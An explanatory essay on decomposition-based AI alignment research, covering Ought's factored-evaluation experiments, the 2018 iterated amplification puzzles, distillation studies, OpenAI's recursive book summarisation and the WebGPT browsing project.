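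In March 2019, Ought stopped asking people to solve problems by decomposition and began asking them to use decomposition to evaluate other people's solutions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) argues that if experts or models can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their work step by step, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. It adds that the decomposition trees for solving interesting problems had turned out to be extremely large.

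Another reason for the change is that a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs some measure of which departures are worse. A construction worker who rewords the question about the river bridge does no harm, but one who forgets the bridge may ruin the estimate, and the recorded trace doesn't show this difference. A judge who compares two answers supplies a reward that a model can learn to increase. Stuhlmüller described the change as a move from amplification with imitation learning to amplification with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than examples.

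In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was honest, after reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One defended the honest answer and the other tried to get a wrong one accepted, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest between two answers, with a new judge.

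By October 2019, more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week, but Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had hoped that participants would develop good strategies as they played, but many of their strategies were too specific to the rules of the game. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, and never reached a verdict. Ought then let the experts agree to pursue only one branch of each tree, and decided that its own staff should design the strategies.

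Christiano, who sat on Ought's board and donated to it, wrote in 2019 that a smaller project was exploring how well existing machine learning could take over the judge's role on simple questions. The project seems to have produced no public results. In its October 2019 account of its machine learning work, Ought listed automating judges as a longer-term aim and gave no results for it.

### A model trained on decomposition steps

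That work did include models that decomposed questions. Saunders, by then on Ought's staff, led the work, and the team used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year.

One system used an existing public dataset of compound questions, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. The model split each question into subquestions, sent them to Google, and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. The system was a decomposition tree with a model at the top and a search engine at the bottom, but its dataset was not recorded from Ought's workers.

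For the other system, Ought began compiling its own set of estimation questions with human decompositions. One was how many cells an adult frog of a particular tiny species has. The record contains a more formal version of the question, the two quantities needed (the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell) and an instruction to divide the first by the second. GPT-2 could learn only from data in a highly structured form like this. On questions held back from training, its predictions matched the human steps 15% of the time.

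That figure probably understates the model's usefulness, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell would be an equally good plan but would not count as a match. Even so, the model learned only a small part of a worker's job. The format contains no notes, no budget and no decisions about which answers to open, and the method of combining the answers is fixed before any answers arrive. Ought therefore trained a model by step imitation on human data it had collected, but only in a narrow domain and from filled-in templates. It did not report training a model on traces from Mosaic or using the estimation model inside a tree. Ought called the results of the two systems weak initial evidence that training language models on decomposition might be promising.

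### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's last published experiment with human workers appeared in January 2020. It simplified the music-review game by having experts write the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes, and another expert picked quotes to rebut each step. Judges saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence.

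Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four people judged each step, giving 2,722 judgments. Nine participants contributed many hours each. The method accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed. Ought decided whether a step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold.

| What judges could see | Judgments | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
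|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: the main claim alone | 826 | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| Depth 1: the main claim with quotes | 344 | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| Depth 2: one step of an argument with subclaims | 1,552 | 69% | 42% | 91% |

The improvement over seeing no evidence is encouraging, but the figures make the method look better than it is. Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare. With two other settings, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59% and 55%, hardly better than calling every claim false. The experiment also couldn't establish that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though some judges at depth 2 had seen more text. That comparison matters most because the method is supposed to improve as trees grow.

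Much of this fragility came from disagreement among the judges, who gave very different estimates for the same step. On average, they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the critic called the activists "kids" and "brats", and a judge who couldn't see the rest of the review had little way of knowing that the critic meant immature adults. Under one representative setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

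Such disagreement is itself a problem for training a model. Ought's original design treated all workers as interchangeable, but here the judgment depended heavily on which worker received the step. A model could learn the spread of answers, but it would need several judgments per step. Copying one judgment at random would reproduce the noise.

Ought released all the arguments and judgments, with the judges' written explanations. Each judgment applies to a clearly defined piece of text, so the dataset could in principle have been used to train an artificial judge. The experiments themselves "don't involve any machine learning" (Evans, 2020, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*).

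### The turn to language models

Ought had already finished its evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, later asked in a comment on Evans's announcement whether this was the final update and what it implied for such schemes, since the results didn't seem conclusive.

In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought explained further that choosing a task for the experiments had been about as hard as choosing or implementing the method. When an experiment failed, the staff often couldn't tell whether decomposition had failed or whether they should have picked a simpler task. Ought said its findings had "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". It expected that a product with real users would determine the tasks and show more quickly whether the method helped.

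That product was Elicit, which Ought first built to help people make forecasts. Ought planned to introduce automation gradually into a forecaster's thinking. In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model. Byun and Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought together, stress in an essay on Elicit that GPT-3 could do many tasks without being trained specifically for them. Elicit became a research assistant that uses language models to search and summarise scientific papers, dividing the work into steps. One of Ought's founders described this as a natural continuation of the experiments with people, now that models could do the work. In 2023 Elicit became a separate company, with $9 million in initial funding.

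The new approach did not immediately give Ought better workers. In 2022 Ought described models as "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers", which limited what it could learn about decomposition from them. It also saw that simply using a larger model might be the best way to fix some of the product's problems.

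## Training with a model of the human

Ought did not report putting a model of its workers back into a decomposition tree. Christiano and colleagues had already done something similar in 2018, using a computer program in place of the human worker. In mid-2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented iterated amplification.

### Four processes running at once

Besides the human H, the method involves the human predictor H' and the question-answering model X. Training runs four processes in parallel:

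1. H answers questions with X's help. Given a question $Q$, H asks a subquestion $Q_1$ and X replies with $A_1$. After a fixed number $k$ of these rounds, H gives a final answer $A$. The software stores the whole transcript, $\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
2. H' learns from these transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The software keeps only each question and its final answer.
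4. X learns to go straight from those questions to those answers.

Only the first process uses H's time. The third can run as long as computers are available, so a modest number of transcripts from H can produce a very large number of training examples for X.

At first, X answers at random, and H can correctly answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H and H' can then rely on X for easy subquestions, which lets them answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would answer.

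Training never actually assembles such a team. For each question, H' asks a few subquestions, and X answers them without asking any of its own. Training therefore builds only one layer of a decomposition tree at a time, and X's answers take the place of the layers below.

### The thirteenth power of a permutation

One task in the 2018 experiments uses permutations. A permutation $\sigma$ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. For example, $\sigma$ might send eight items round in a loop: 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1. The task is then to find where item 1 ends up after 13 steps, written $\sigma^{13}(1)$.

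H splits such questions by halving the number of steps:

$$\sigma^{2m}(x)=\sigma^m(\sigma^m(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2m+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^m(\sigma^m(x)))$$

Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H asks for two sixth powers and one single step. With correct replies, the transcript looks like this:

| Part of the transcript | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | What is $\sigma^{13}(1)$? | The set of training questions |
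| $Q_1$ | What is $\sigma^{6}(1)$? | H |
| $A_1$ | 3 | X |
| $Q_2$ | What is $\sigma^{6}(3)$? | H |
| $A_2$ | 8 | X |
| $Q_3$ | What is $\sigma(8)$? | H |
| $A_3$ | 5 | Looked up in the definition of $\sigma$ |
| $A$ | 5 | H |

Christiano and colleagues call the last subquestion a primitive question. The software answers it correctly and immediately, without involving X. True information about the permutation enters the training data through the answers to primitive questions.

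H never sees the full definition of $\sigma$ and doesn't need it. It halves the exponent, uses each reply in the next question, and asks for one more application of $\sigma$ if the exponent was odd. Exponents in the experiments were written in binary, where 13 is 1101 and 6 is 110, so halving means deleting the last digit, and the extra application is needed if that digit is 1. A model can learn this rule from few examples. X's task is harder, because it receives the whole definition of $\sigma$ and has to find $\sigma^6(1)$ directly.

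Splitting the thirteenth power all the way down takes 13 single look-ups, as many as following the arrows 13 times. The rule therefore saves work only once X has learned to jump several steps at once.

X learns the powers roughly in order. Squares and cubes require only primitive questions, so H' soon answers them correctly. Once X has learned these, H' can work out the fourth to seventh powers, then the eighth to fifteenth, and so on up to the sixty-third. H' gets the thirteenth power right only if X answers both sixth-power questions correctly, and Christiano and colleagues found that at each level the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning to copy.

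### What each model learns to predict

Christiano and colleagues describe the training of both models in words. Both produce text one token (here, one symbol) at a time, and the usual loss for such models is the negative log-probability of the correct tokens. For H', with parameters $\phi$, that gives

$$L_{H'}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\phi(Q_i\mid Q,Q_1,A_1,\dots,Q_{i-1},A_{i-1})+\log p_\phi(A\mid Q,Q_1,A_1,\dots,Q_k,A_k)\Big]$$

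For X, with parameters $\theta$, it gives

$$L_X(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\big[\log q_\theta(A\mid Q,C)\big]$$

where $C$ is the context, meaning the material that the question is about. In the example, $C$ is the definition of $\sigma$.

The first loss covers the tokens of the three subquestions and the final answer. The subanswers 3, 8 and 5 are part of the input, but H' does not learn to predict them, because H did not choose them. The second loss covers only the tokens of the final answer.

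Neither loss uses the true answer. The $A$ in the second loss is the answer H' produced, so if H' or X made a mistake, X learns it. The targets also shift constantly as X changes. The researchers therefore had H' query an average of X's recent versions, over about 1,000 batches of training data, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

### Why H' has to keep learning

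H' has to predict how H will respond to X's answers, and those answers change during training. This matters little for permutations, because H treats a wrong subanswer just like a right one. It matters more in another task, finding the length of the shortest path from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

To find the distance from $x$ to $y$, H checks whether a link runs directly from $x$ to $y$, and if so answers 1. Otherwise, it asks X for the first point on the way, $z$, and checks whether a link runs from $x$ to $z$. If not, H answers "?". If so, it asks X for the distance from $z$ to $y$ and adds 1.

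Early in training, X's suggestions for $z$ are mostly nonsense, so most of H's transcripts would end in 1 or "?". An H' trained only on these transcripts would see very few cases in which H adds one to a distance. Later, when X suggests sensible points and reports distances of 3 or 5, this H' would have to respond to subanswers unlike any in its training data. The clones of the aircraft pilots failed for much the same reason when they left the range of the recorded flights.

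H therefore keeps answering questions with the current version of X, and H' keeps learning from the new transcripts. If H were a person, they would have to remain available throughout training. An archive of traces from people assisted by other people would not be enough, because it would contain few examples of how a worker responds to X's particular mistakes.

### Five puzzles and a program in place of the human

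In the 2018 experiments, H was a short program that the researchers wrote for each task, so H' learned to imitate a program rather than a human worker. OpenAI explained that a real human would introduce complications and that it planned to use one later.

The table gives the five tasks at their largest size, along with the number of times the researchers called the program during training.

| Task | Question for X | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
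|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 applications of a permutation of 64 items? | Halve the number of steps | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given 64 definitions, many of which refer to other variables? | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this point? | Find a point nearer the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
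| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another, in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in place of the first asterisk, then 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

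Each task started with small puzzles of size 8. The puzzles grew whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified system's answers, not counting the answer "?". For comparison, the researchers trained a model by supervised learning, with the true answers as labels. This model also had to start with small puzzles to learn in a reasonable time.

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, since H' and X each had to run 3 to 10 times to produce one answer. X reused each answer about ten times, which limited the extra computation. The aim was to match supervised learning with less information. Supervised learning on tens of millions of true answers should be hard to beat, and X came close to matching it without being given those answers.

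Iterated amplification would require far less input from an expert than supervised learning. It needed at most 24,000 calls to the program on any task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The two kinds of input differ, since a label answers a whole question and the program only helps to split questions and combine replies. Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it alone, and they expect it to remain easier to learn on realistic tasks, even if those need far more than 24,000 calls.

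Christiano published the original code with a warning not to expect it to work. *Usable implementation of IDA available* later announced a repaired version, including changes by Saunders, that let others run the experiment. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the method. With the repaired code, a very small model gets close to 100% accuracy on easy permutation problems after about 4,000 training steps. The developer of the repaired version used it to study what happens when H makes mistakes.

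Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications in their experiments:

- A program replaced the human. The results therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way in which they would do it.
- A computer could work out the true answer to every question. This made the experiments cheap and easy to check, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody can do this.
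- X learned by copying the amplified system's answers. For many important uses, the researchers would instead expect to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to score highly on it.
- The training questions suited the method from the start. They have to cover every subquestion that H might ask, as well as the questions that people care about.

The last of these is easy to underestimate. If the researchers had picked exponents evenly from 2 to 63, more than half would have been 32 or higher, and only 3% would have been the squares and cubes on which all the other answers depend. They instead picked one of five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) at random first, so that a fifth of the questions were about squares and cubes. For a transit system, the designer would have to guess how often workers will ask about river bridges before knowing whether any will.

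The first simplification matters most for anyone hoping to imitate human workers. The program's rule for permutations fits on one line and always splits the same question in the same way, whereas Ought's judges gave very different estimates for the same step of an argument. The puzzles are also unusually uniform. As Evans and colleagues point out, the researchers trained a new model for each puzzle, and each puzzle splits into smaller ones of the same kind. By contrast, a transit comparison splits into a forecast, a cost estimate and a search for risks, and a single H' would have to handle all three.

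### Why build a tree and then discard it?

A reader of Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk on Ought's plans wondered what the decomposition was for. If X learns only from questions and final answers, it makes no difference whether those answers came from a tree of workers with narrow views or from a few people thinking together normally, and the few people would be much quicker. The plan also looked circular to the reader. It starts from the worry that bare questions and answers teach good reasoning poorly, so people write out their reasoning in small steps. But that takes far too long for hard questions, so a model learns from bare questions and answers after all.

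The reader accepted that it makes sense to divide a task that is too hard for one person, but objected to splitting a question that people could have answered whole.

Christiano's 2019 case for supporting Ought contains a reply that satisfied the reader. Ought limited how much judges could read, and Christiano described this as a warm-up for situations in which experts know things they could not explain to any single judge in a reasonable time. In those situations, no small group's answers could replace the tree's, so the tree is the only source of training data.

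This explains the purpose of the experiments, but it means accepting much of the objection. Where a small group can answer well, X might as well learn from the group. The reply also depends on practice under artificial limits carrying over to real ones. If a judge has read only part of a review, another worker can supply the missing facts in a sentence, but what someone lacks when they have never studied physics may not be something sentences can convey. Ought met this problem with its example of the mathematics textbook.

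Another reply, which applies even to questions that people can answer, is that a model can answer many more of them. Stuhlmüller suggested that people who decompose a question are in effect specifying a method, which software can then apply to a huge number of other questions. In the 2018 experiments, for example, after 7,000 calls to the program, H' could go on producing answers about permutations for as long as X needed them, whereas a small group of people would have had to answer millions of questions. But this advantage depends on H' being an accurate copy, and in these experiments it had to copy only a one-line rule, which is very easy to copy.

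X usually can't keep the tree because it is too big, and in the shortest-path task the tree is infinite. To find the first point on the way from $x$ to $y$, the program first asks X that same question. It then gets a second suggestion, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of $x$, and returns whichever looks better. The subquestion is no smaller than the question, so workers who answered every subquestion this way would never finish. The method works because X can always give some answer, and comparing two suggestions tends to improve on it.

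### Whether the steps leave anything behind

The circularity worry is harder to dismiss. Even if every answer X learns from comes from steps a person would endorse, X could reach the same answers in another way.

Recent experiments give some idea of what happens when a model learns a procedure in steps and then has to do without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks such as keeping a running total. In one version the network receives up to 25 numbers and has to add them modulo 7, which means that the total starts again from 0 whenever it reaches 7. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

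- Networks that saw only the final total failed to learn the task.
- Networks that learned to write out every intermediate total succeeded, and they also did well on unusual inputs.
- Other networks began by writing out every total, and the researchers then removed the intermediate totals from the training examples a few at a time. Many of these networks learned to give the final total directly.

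So steps can teach a model something that answers alone do not, even if the finished model never writes a step. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved this for a simplified one-layer network. The network receives a string of bits and must report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, without being told which positions count. Learning this from examples that give only the answer is computationally hard. But if the examples at first include the running result after each relevant position, and the researchers then remove these results one by one, the network provably learns to answer correctly for every possible input, in time polynomial in the string's length.

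But the experiments also support the objector. Networks that had stopped writing out their steps were much less likely to do well on inputs whose totals the researchers had deliberately skewed than networks that still wrote them out. For two of the tasks, Tsilivis and colleagues show that accuracy on these inputs fell as more steps were removed. Even a single-layer network could learn to answer directly, and extra width helped more than extra depth, which suggests that the networks found shortcuts that process many inputs at once rather than carrying out the same steps internally. The proof avoids this problem because it fixes in advance the part of the network that computes odd and even. The researchers think this is the main reason the proof's result is stronger than what they found in the experiments.

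Results with larger language models are also mixed. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* took several techniques that have a language model do intermediate work before it answers, and trained the model to give the improved answers immediately. For several of these techniques, including Branch-Solve-Merge, the training improved the model's direct answers. But it did not work for chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step, according to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails*.

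None of this directly tests iterated amplification, because X is never given any steps, even at the beginning. It gets subquestions only as separate questions with their own answers. We can't tell from the 2018 tasks what X loses by this, since supervised learning on answers alone could solve them too, given enough labels. If the steps do help, it would make sense to give them to X. Evans and colleagues proposed comparing iterated amplification with a model that learns from the same data to produce both the decomposition and the answer.

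A designer may not have to choose between a network that answers directly and one that writes out its steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a single network that could do both, using a random mixture of examples with many steps and few steps, along with a hint about how long the answer should be. An overseer could then ask to see the steps behind a doubtful answer, but would still need some assurance that the direct answer and the written steps agree on questions unlike those in training, where the running-total networks had trouble. For this reason, Stuhlmüller expected in 2018 that distillation would need more than imitation, including adversarial training (deliberately searching for inputs on which the model goes wrong) and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

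### The projects proposed in 2019

Evans and colleagues proposed three projects that would have taken the method beyond the 2018 puzzles. One was a way to keep using the slow, amplified system after distillation. The model would first answer each question directly, then decide whether to also split it up and work through the parts. It could base this decision on its confidence, provided that its confidence matched how often it was right. It would answer easy questions quickly and split up those on which distillation had probably failed.

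The second project was about networks that learn from a record of a computer program's internal steps, including each basic operation and each call from one procedure to another. This record resembles a decomposition trace in which the program is the worker. Evans and colleagues describe an earlier system whose learned procedures could call themselves. The network's memory was wiped at every call, much as an Ought worker starts each workspace knowing nothing about the others. The system solved every test problem in a few simple tasks, including problems larger than those it had trained on. Evans and colleagues wanted to reproduce such results in a more general system that could also learn from human decompositions in ordinary language.

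Human workers had their clearest role in the remaining project, which was on mathematics. Suppose the task is to find the slope of $f$ at $x = 1$, where $f(x) = x\,g(x) + 3x^3$ and $g(y) = y - 2$. One worker can write $f$ as $3x^3 + x^2 - 2x$, so that later workers don't need to know about $g$. A second, who sees only this polynomial, can differentiate it to get $9x^2 + 2x - 2$, and a third can substitute $x = 1$ to get 9.

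The project would have trained on an existing set of school-level questions written in a mix of English and notation. A standard transformer answered 76% of test questions correctly when they resembled its training questions, but only 50% when they went beyond them, for instance by using larger numbers. Evans and colleagues hoped that splitting questions up would help most with the second kind. They also wanted to know whether a model trained on few labelled answers could rival one trained on many.

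The proposal recommended starting with decompositions generated by a program rather than written by people. The questions came from a program that builds complicated questions out of simpler ones, and running it in reverse would split them up again. For example, one question defines $j$ as $-5-28$ and asks whether $j/6 \times (-14)$ is a composite number. The reversed program would separate the arithmetic, which gives 77, from the question of whether 77 is composite. Human decompositions would come later, and it was an open question whether a model could learn from them at all. Evans and colleagues considered human data the more general approach, because nobody can write a program that splits up questions in subjects like common-sense reasoning.

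They were not working on any of the three projects and published the proposals to encourage others. In the comments on the online summary, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, two readers asked for a follow-up post if anyone took the projects on or decided against them. No published work appears to have carried out the mathematics project with human decompositions. The closest in method was Ought's estimation model later that year, which learned from steps that people had written but estimated quantities such as the number of cells in a frog. EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing open language models, worked on a more similar subject when it used decomposition to get GPT-3 through arithmetic that the model could not otherwise do, but it did not use human traces for training.

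## Language models trained on human steps

GPT-3 could learn from ordinary English, so researchers no longer had to fit workers' steps into templates, as Ought had done with GPT-2. In 2021, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of human work. One project used a model at every node of a decomposition tree but recorded only the workers' answers, while the other recorded almost every move a worker made but had no tree. Two smaller projects focused on what both had left out, the thoughts between moves and the choice of how to split a task.

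### Summarising novels in a fixed tree

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that could summarise whole novels. A person needed over 12 hours to read one and more than an hour to write the summary, so collecting thousands of examples directly would have been very expensive. GPT-3 could also take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time.

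An algorithm therefore cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. A worker summarised each passage, another worker summarised a batch of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. An average book produced about 200 passages and 20 batches, usually with two more levels above them.

The algorithm did all the splitting, so the model only had to learn how to respond. In the loss for H' from iterated amplification, this leaves the term for the final answer and removes the terms for the subquestions, so each workspace contributes one action.

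The workspace held the text to summarise, preceded by as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. This worker therefore had some context from earlier in the story, unlike most of Ought's workers. People produced about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons for it in total. They wrote the summary themselves in a demonstration and chose the better of two model-written summaries in a comparison. They judged a summary only against the text in the workspace, even when that text was itself a faulty summary of the book.

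The people sometimes knew more than the workspace contained. To save time, they usually worked through the opening passages of a book in one go, so they remembered passages that the model could see only in summary. Wu and colleagues called this "contamination" and listed it among their mistakes. Ought's rule that nobody should work on neighbouring questions would have prevented it but required more reading.

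#### Copying summaries against learning from comparisons

The researchers first trained the summariser by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations. They then used the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to score highly on it.

To find out which kind of data was worth more, they ran a separate test on opening passages with a smaller version of GPT-3, which had 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion:

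| Human data for cloning alone | Human data for cloning plus reinforcement learning | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | About equal |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | Cloning plus reinforcement learning, by a clear margin |

Comparisons were also over three times as fast to collect. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes including reading, while a comparison took about 1.8 minutes when people compared three summaries of the same passage. At those rates, 20,000 demonstrations take about 2,200 hours of work, and the better-performing mixture takes about 1,400.

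Comparisons helped more than further demonstrations, even though a comparison carries at most one bit of information and a written summary may carry thousands. By that stage the model could already write a passable summary, so another demonstration showed it only one more acceptable way of doing so, while a comparison showed it which of its own failings mattered to people. Ought had given much the same reason in 2019 for moving from imitation to rewards, and this measurement supports it, at least for a task with many good answers.

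During reinforcement learning, the model at one point began too many summaries with a character's name and the word "reflects". The researchers then stopped building each round of training on the last and started every round from the latest cloned model instead.

#### How good the summaries were

For the main test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the reading site Goodreads, none of which were in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. Human-written summaries averaged about 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), so the model occasionally matched people but was usually much worse. At the largest size, models trained with reinforcement learning did clearly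 better than those trained only to imitate human demonstrations.

Whole-book summaries also scored well below the individual summaries that went into them. This is expected, since each level inherits the mistakes of the one below and no later worker may check the original text. For instance, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the worker with that passage couldn't tell what the request was for and reported a marriage proposal. Other failures came from many workers each making a reasonable choice about what to leave out, as when one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

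The model's inputs shifted during training, as they had in the 2018 experiments, where H' had to keep learning for the same reason. Above the bottom level, the model reads model-written summaries, which change whenever training changes the model. The researchers therefore started with the first passages of each book, moved up to the first batch once those summaries looked reasonable, and only then trained on the whole tree.

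The last stage turned out to be unnecessary, since a model trained only on the first batch and its passages summarised whole books about as well as one trained on every part of the tree. The final 175-billion-parameter model, trained on the full tree, was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not determine why, and could not rule out a bug. The success of the model trained on less of the tree suggests that a worker trained near the bottom can take over positions higher up without new human data. But every position in this tree involves the same job, shortening a text, which made the transfer about as easy as it could be. Transfer is harder when the jobs differ. For example, a worker who has learned to estimate construction costs has had no practice at weighing them against passenger comfort.

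The model also brought in knowledge that no workspace contained. When Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in *Harry Potter*, including the villain, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. One of the 40 test books was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and a summary of it mentioned characters who appear only in the trilogy. An overseer tracing such a statement down the tree would find no source for it.

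#### What a richer tree might have added

The workers in this tree summarised the book without knowing what a reader wanted to find out. In a small side experiment, the researchers added a reader's question to every workspace and told the model to answer it or else summarise whatever was relevant. The resulting text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This required no new training, but the researchers had to run the whole tree again for each question.

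A more complicated decomposition would have let workers ask each other questions. In the online discussion *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, a commenter who appears to have worked on the project gave the example of a character who appears in the second chapter but is missing from the summary of the first. The worker on the second chapter should be able to ask a model that has read the first who the character is. The commenter thought that, in hindsight, the team should have gone straight to more complicated decompositions, and that the fixed tree would produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books. The fixed tree appealed for oversight because the amount of human data it needs hardly grows with the length of the book.

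Wu and colleagues did not carry out distillation, the other half of iterated amplification. A single model that summarized a whole book in one step would have needed a far longer context window than GPT-3's, and it would have saved little computation, because reading the passages took up most of it.

### Recording people as they search the web

A few months later, OpenAI recorded the part of a worker's job that the book project had left to an algorithm. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by using a text-only web browser. Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested the project, and Saunders, who had led Ought's machine learning work, was a co-author. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow.

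At each step, the model receives a written description of the browser: the question, the visible part of the current page, the actions so far and some other details. It replies with one command. The program carries out the command and sends a new description, and the model remembers nothing except what that description contains. This is very nearly Ought's 2018 design for a stateless worker. The commands also correspond fairly well to the actions in a workspace:

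| Browser command | Closest action in a decomposition workspace |
|---|---|
| Search for a phrase | Ask a subquestion |
| Click a link, scroll, go back, or find some text on the page | Open a pointer |
| Quote an extract from the page | Write a note |
| Stop browsing and answer | Reply |
| Stop because the question is nonsensical or controversial | Decline to answer |

When browsing ends, the model writes its answer using only the question and the quotations. This step resembles a separate worker's task because the writer can't go back to a page. Answering accounted for slightly more of the differences in answer quality than browsing did, although browsing took many more steps.

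#### The demonstrations

People demonstrated the task in a graphical version of the same browser. Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each on average, or about 1,550 hours in total. Each recording contains a series of commands, and each command is a training example.

The researchers also collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. Each comparison took about ten minutes because the judge had to check every claim in both answers against that answer's references. Even so, two judges agreed only 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement.

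Fifty-six contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, but five of them supplied about half. The contractors were mostly graduates who had passed a paid trial. A model cloned from such data largely copies the habits of a few capable people. This is probably better for consistency than using a mixture of judges like those in Ought's last experiment, who disagreed so much, but it is poorer evidence about how well the method would work with other workers.

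The recordings are incomplete traces. A person who reads four pages and then searches for something new remembers all four, while the model receives only a list of its past actions and the extracts it has quoted. Nakano and colleagues added the list because the model can't remember its earlier actions as a person can. If a sentence that the person read but didn't quote prompted the new search, the recording includes the search but not what prompted it.

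The worker also doesn't delegate to anyone else. A search phrase is a kind of subquestion, but it returns a page of links, and the same worker has to do everything that follows. Nakano and colleagues doubted that they could easily split their tasks into much simpler ones, though they thought it worth trying. So a model trained on these recordings learns how to look things up, but not how to write a question that someone else could answer without knowing the background.

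#### Cloning and what came after it

The cloned model learned to predict the demonstrators' commands, including the text of their searches, quotations and answers. Without this training, GPT-3 could not use the browser, because it had no information about which commands existed. Nakano and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and tried two ways of using it to improve on the clone. The first was reinforcement learning, and the second was best-of-64, in which the clone answers the question 64 times and the reward model selects the best attempt.

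| Answers compared (largest model) | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against the clone | 58% |
| Best-of-64 against the clone | 68% |
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted answer on Reddit | 69% |

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 added little. One explanation Nakano and colleagues offered for the success of best-of-64 is that the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model visits many more sites, and the reward model chooses among the attempts after they are finished.

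Best-of-64 beat the clone 68% of the time and the demonstrators 56% of the time. These figures imply that judges would have preferred the clone's own answers to the demonstrators' roughly 37% of the time, if preferences work like chess ratings, which is the assumption behind the reward model. So imitating steps produced a worker somewhat worse than the people it copied, and it surpassed them only when a second model selected among its answers. Using this selection throughout a decomposition tree, with every worker making 64 attempts of up to 100 commands each, would multiply the compute required by 64.

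More demonstrations would have helped, though slowly. Each doubling of the data raised the clone's score by about 0.13 on the reward model's scale, which corresponds to judges preferring the clone trained on the larger set about 53% of the time. Tuning the cloning carefully helped more, and closed much of the initial gap between the clone and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

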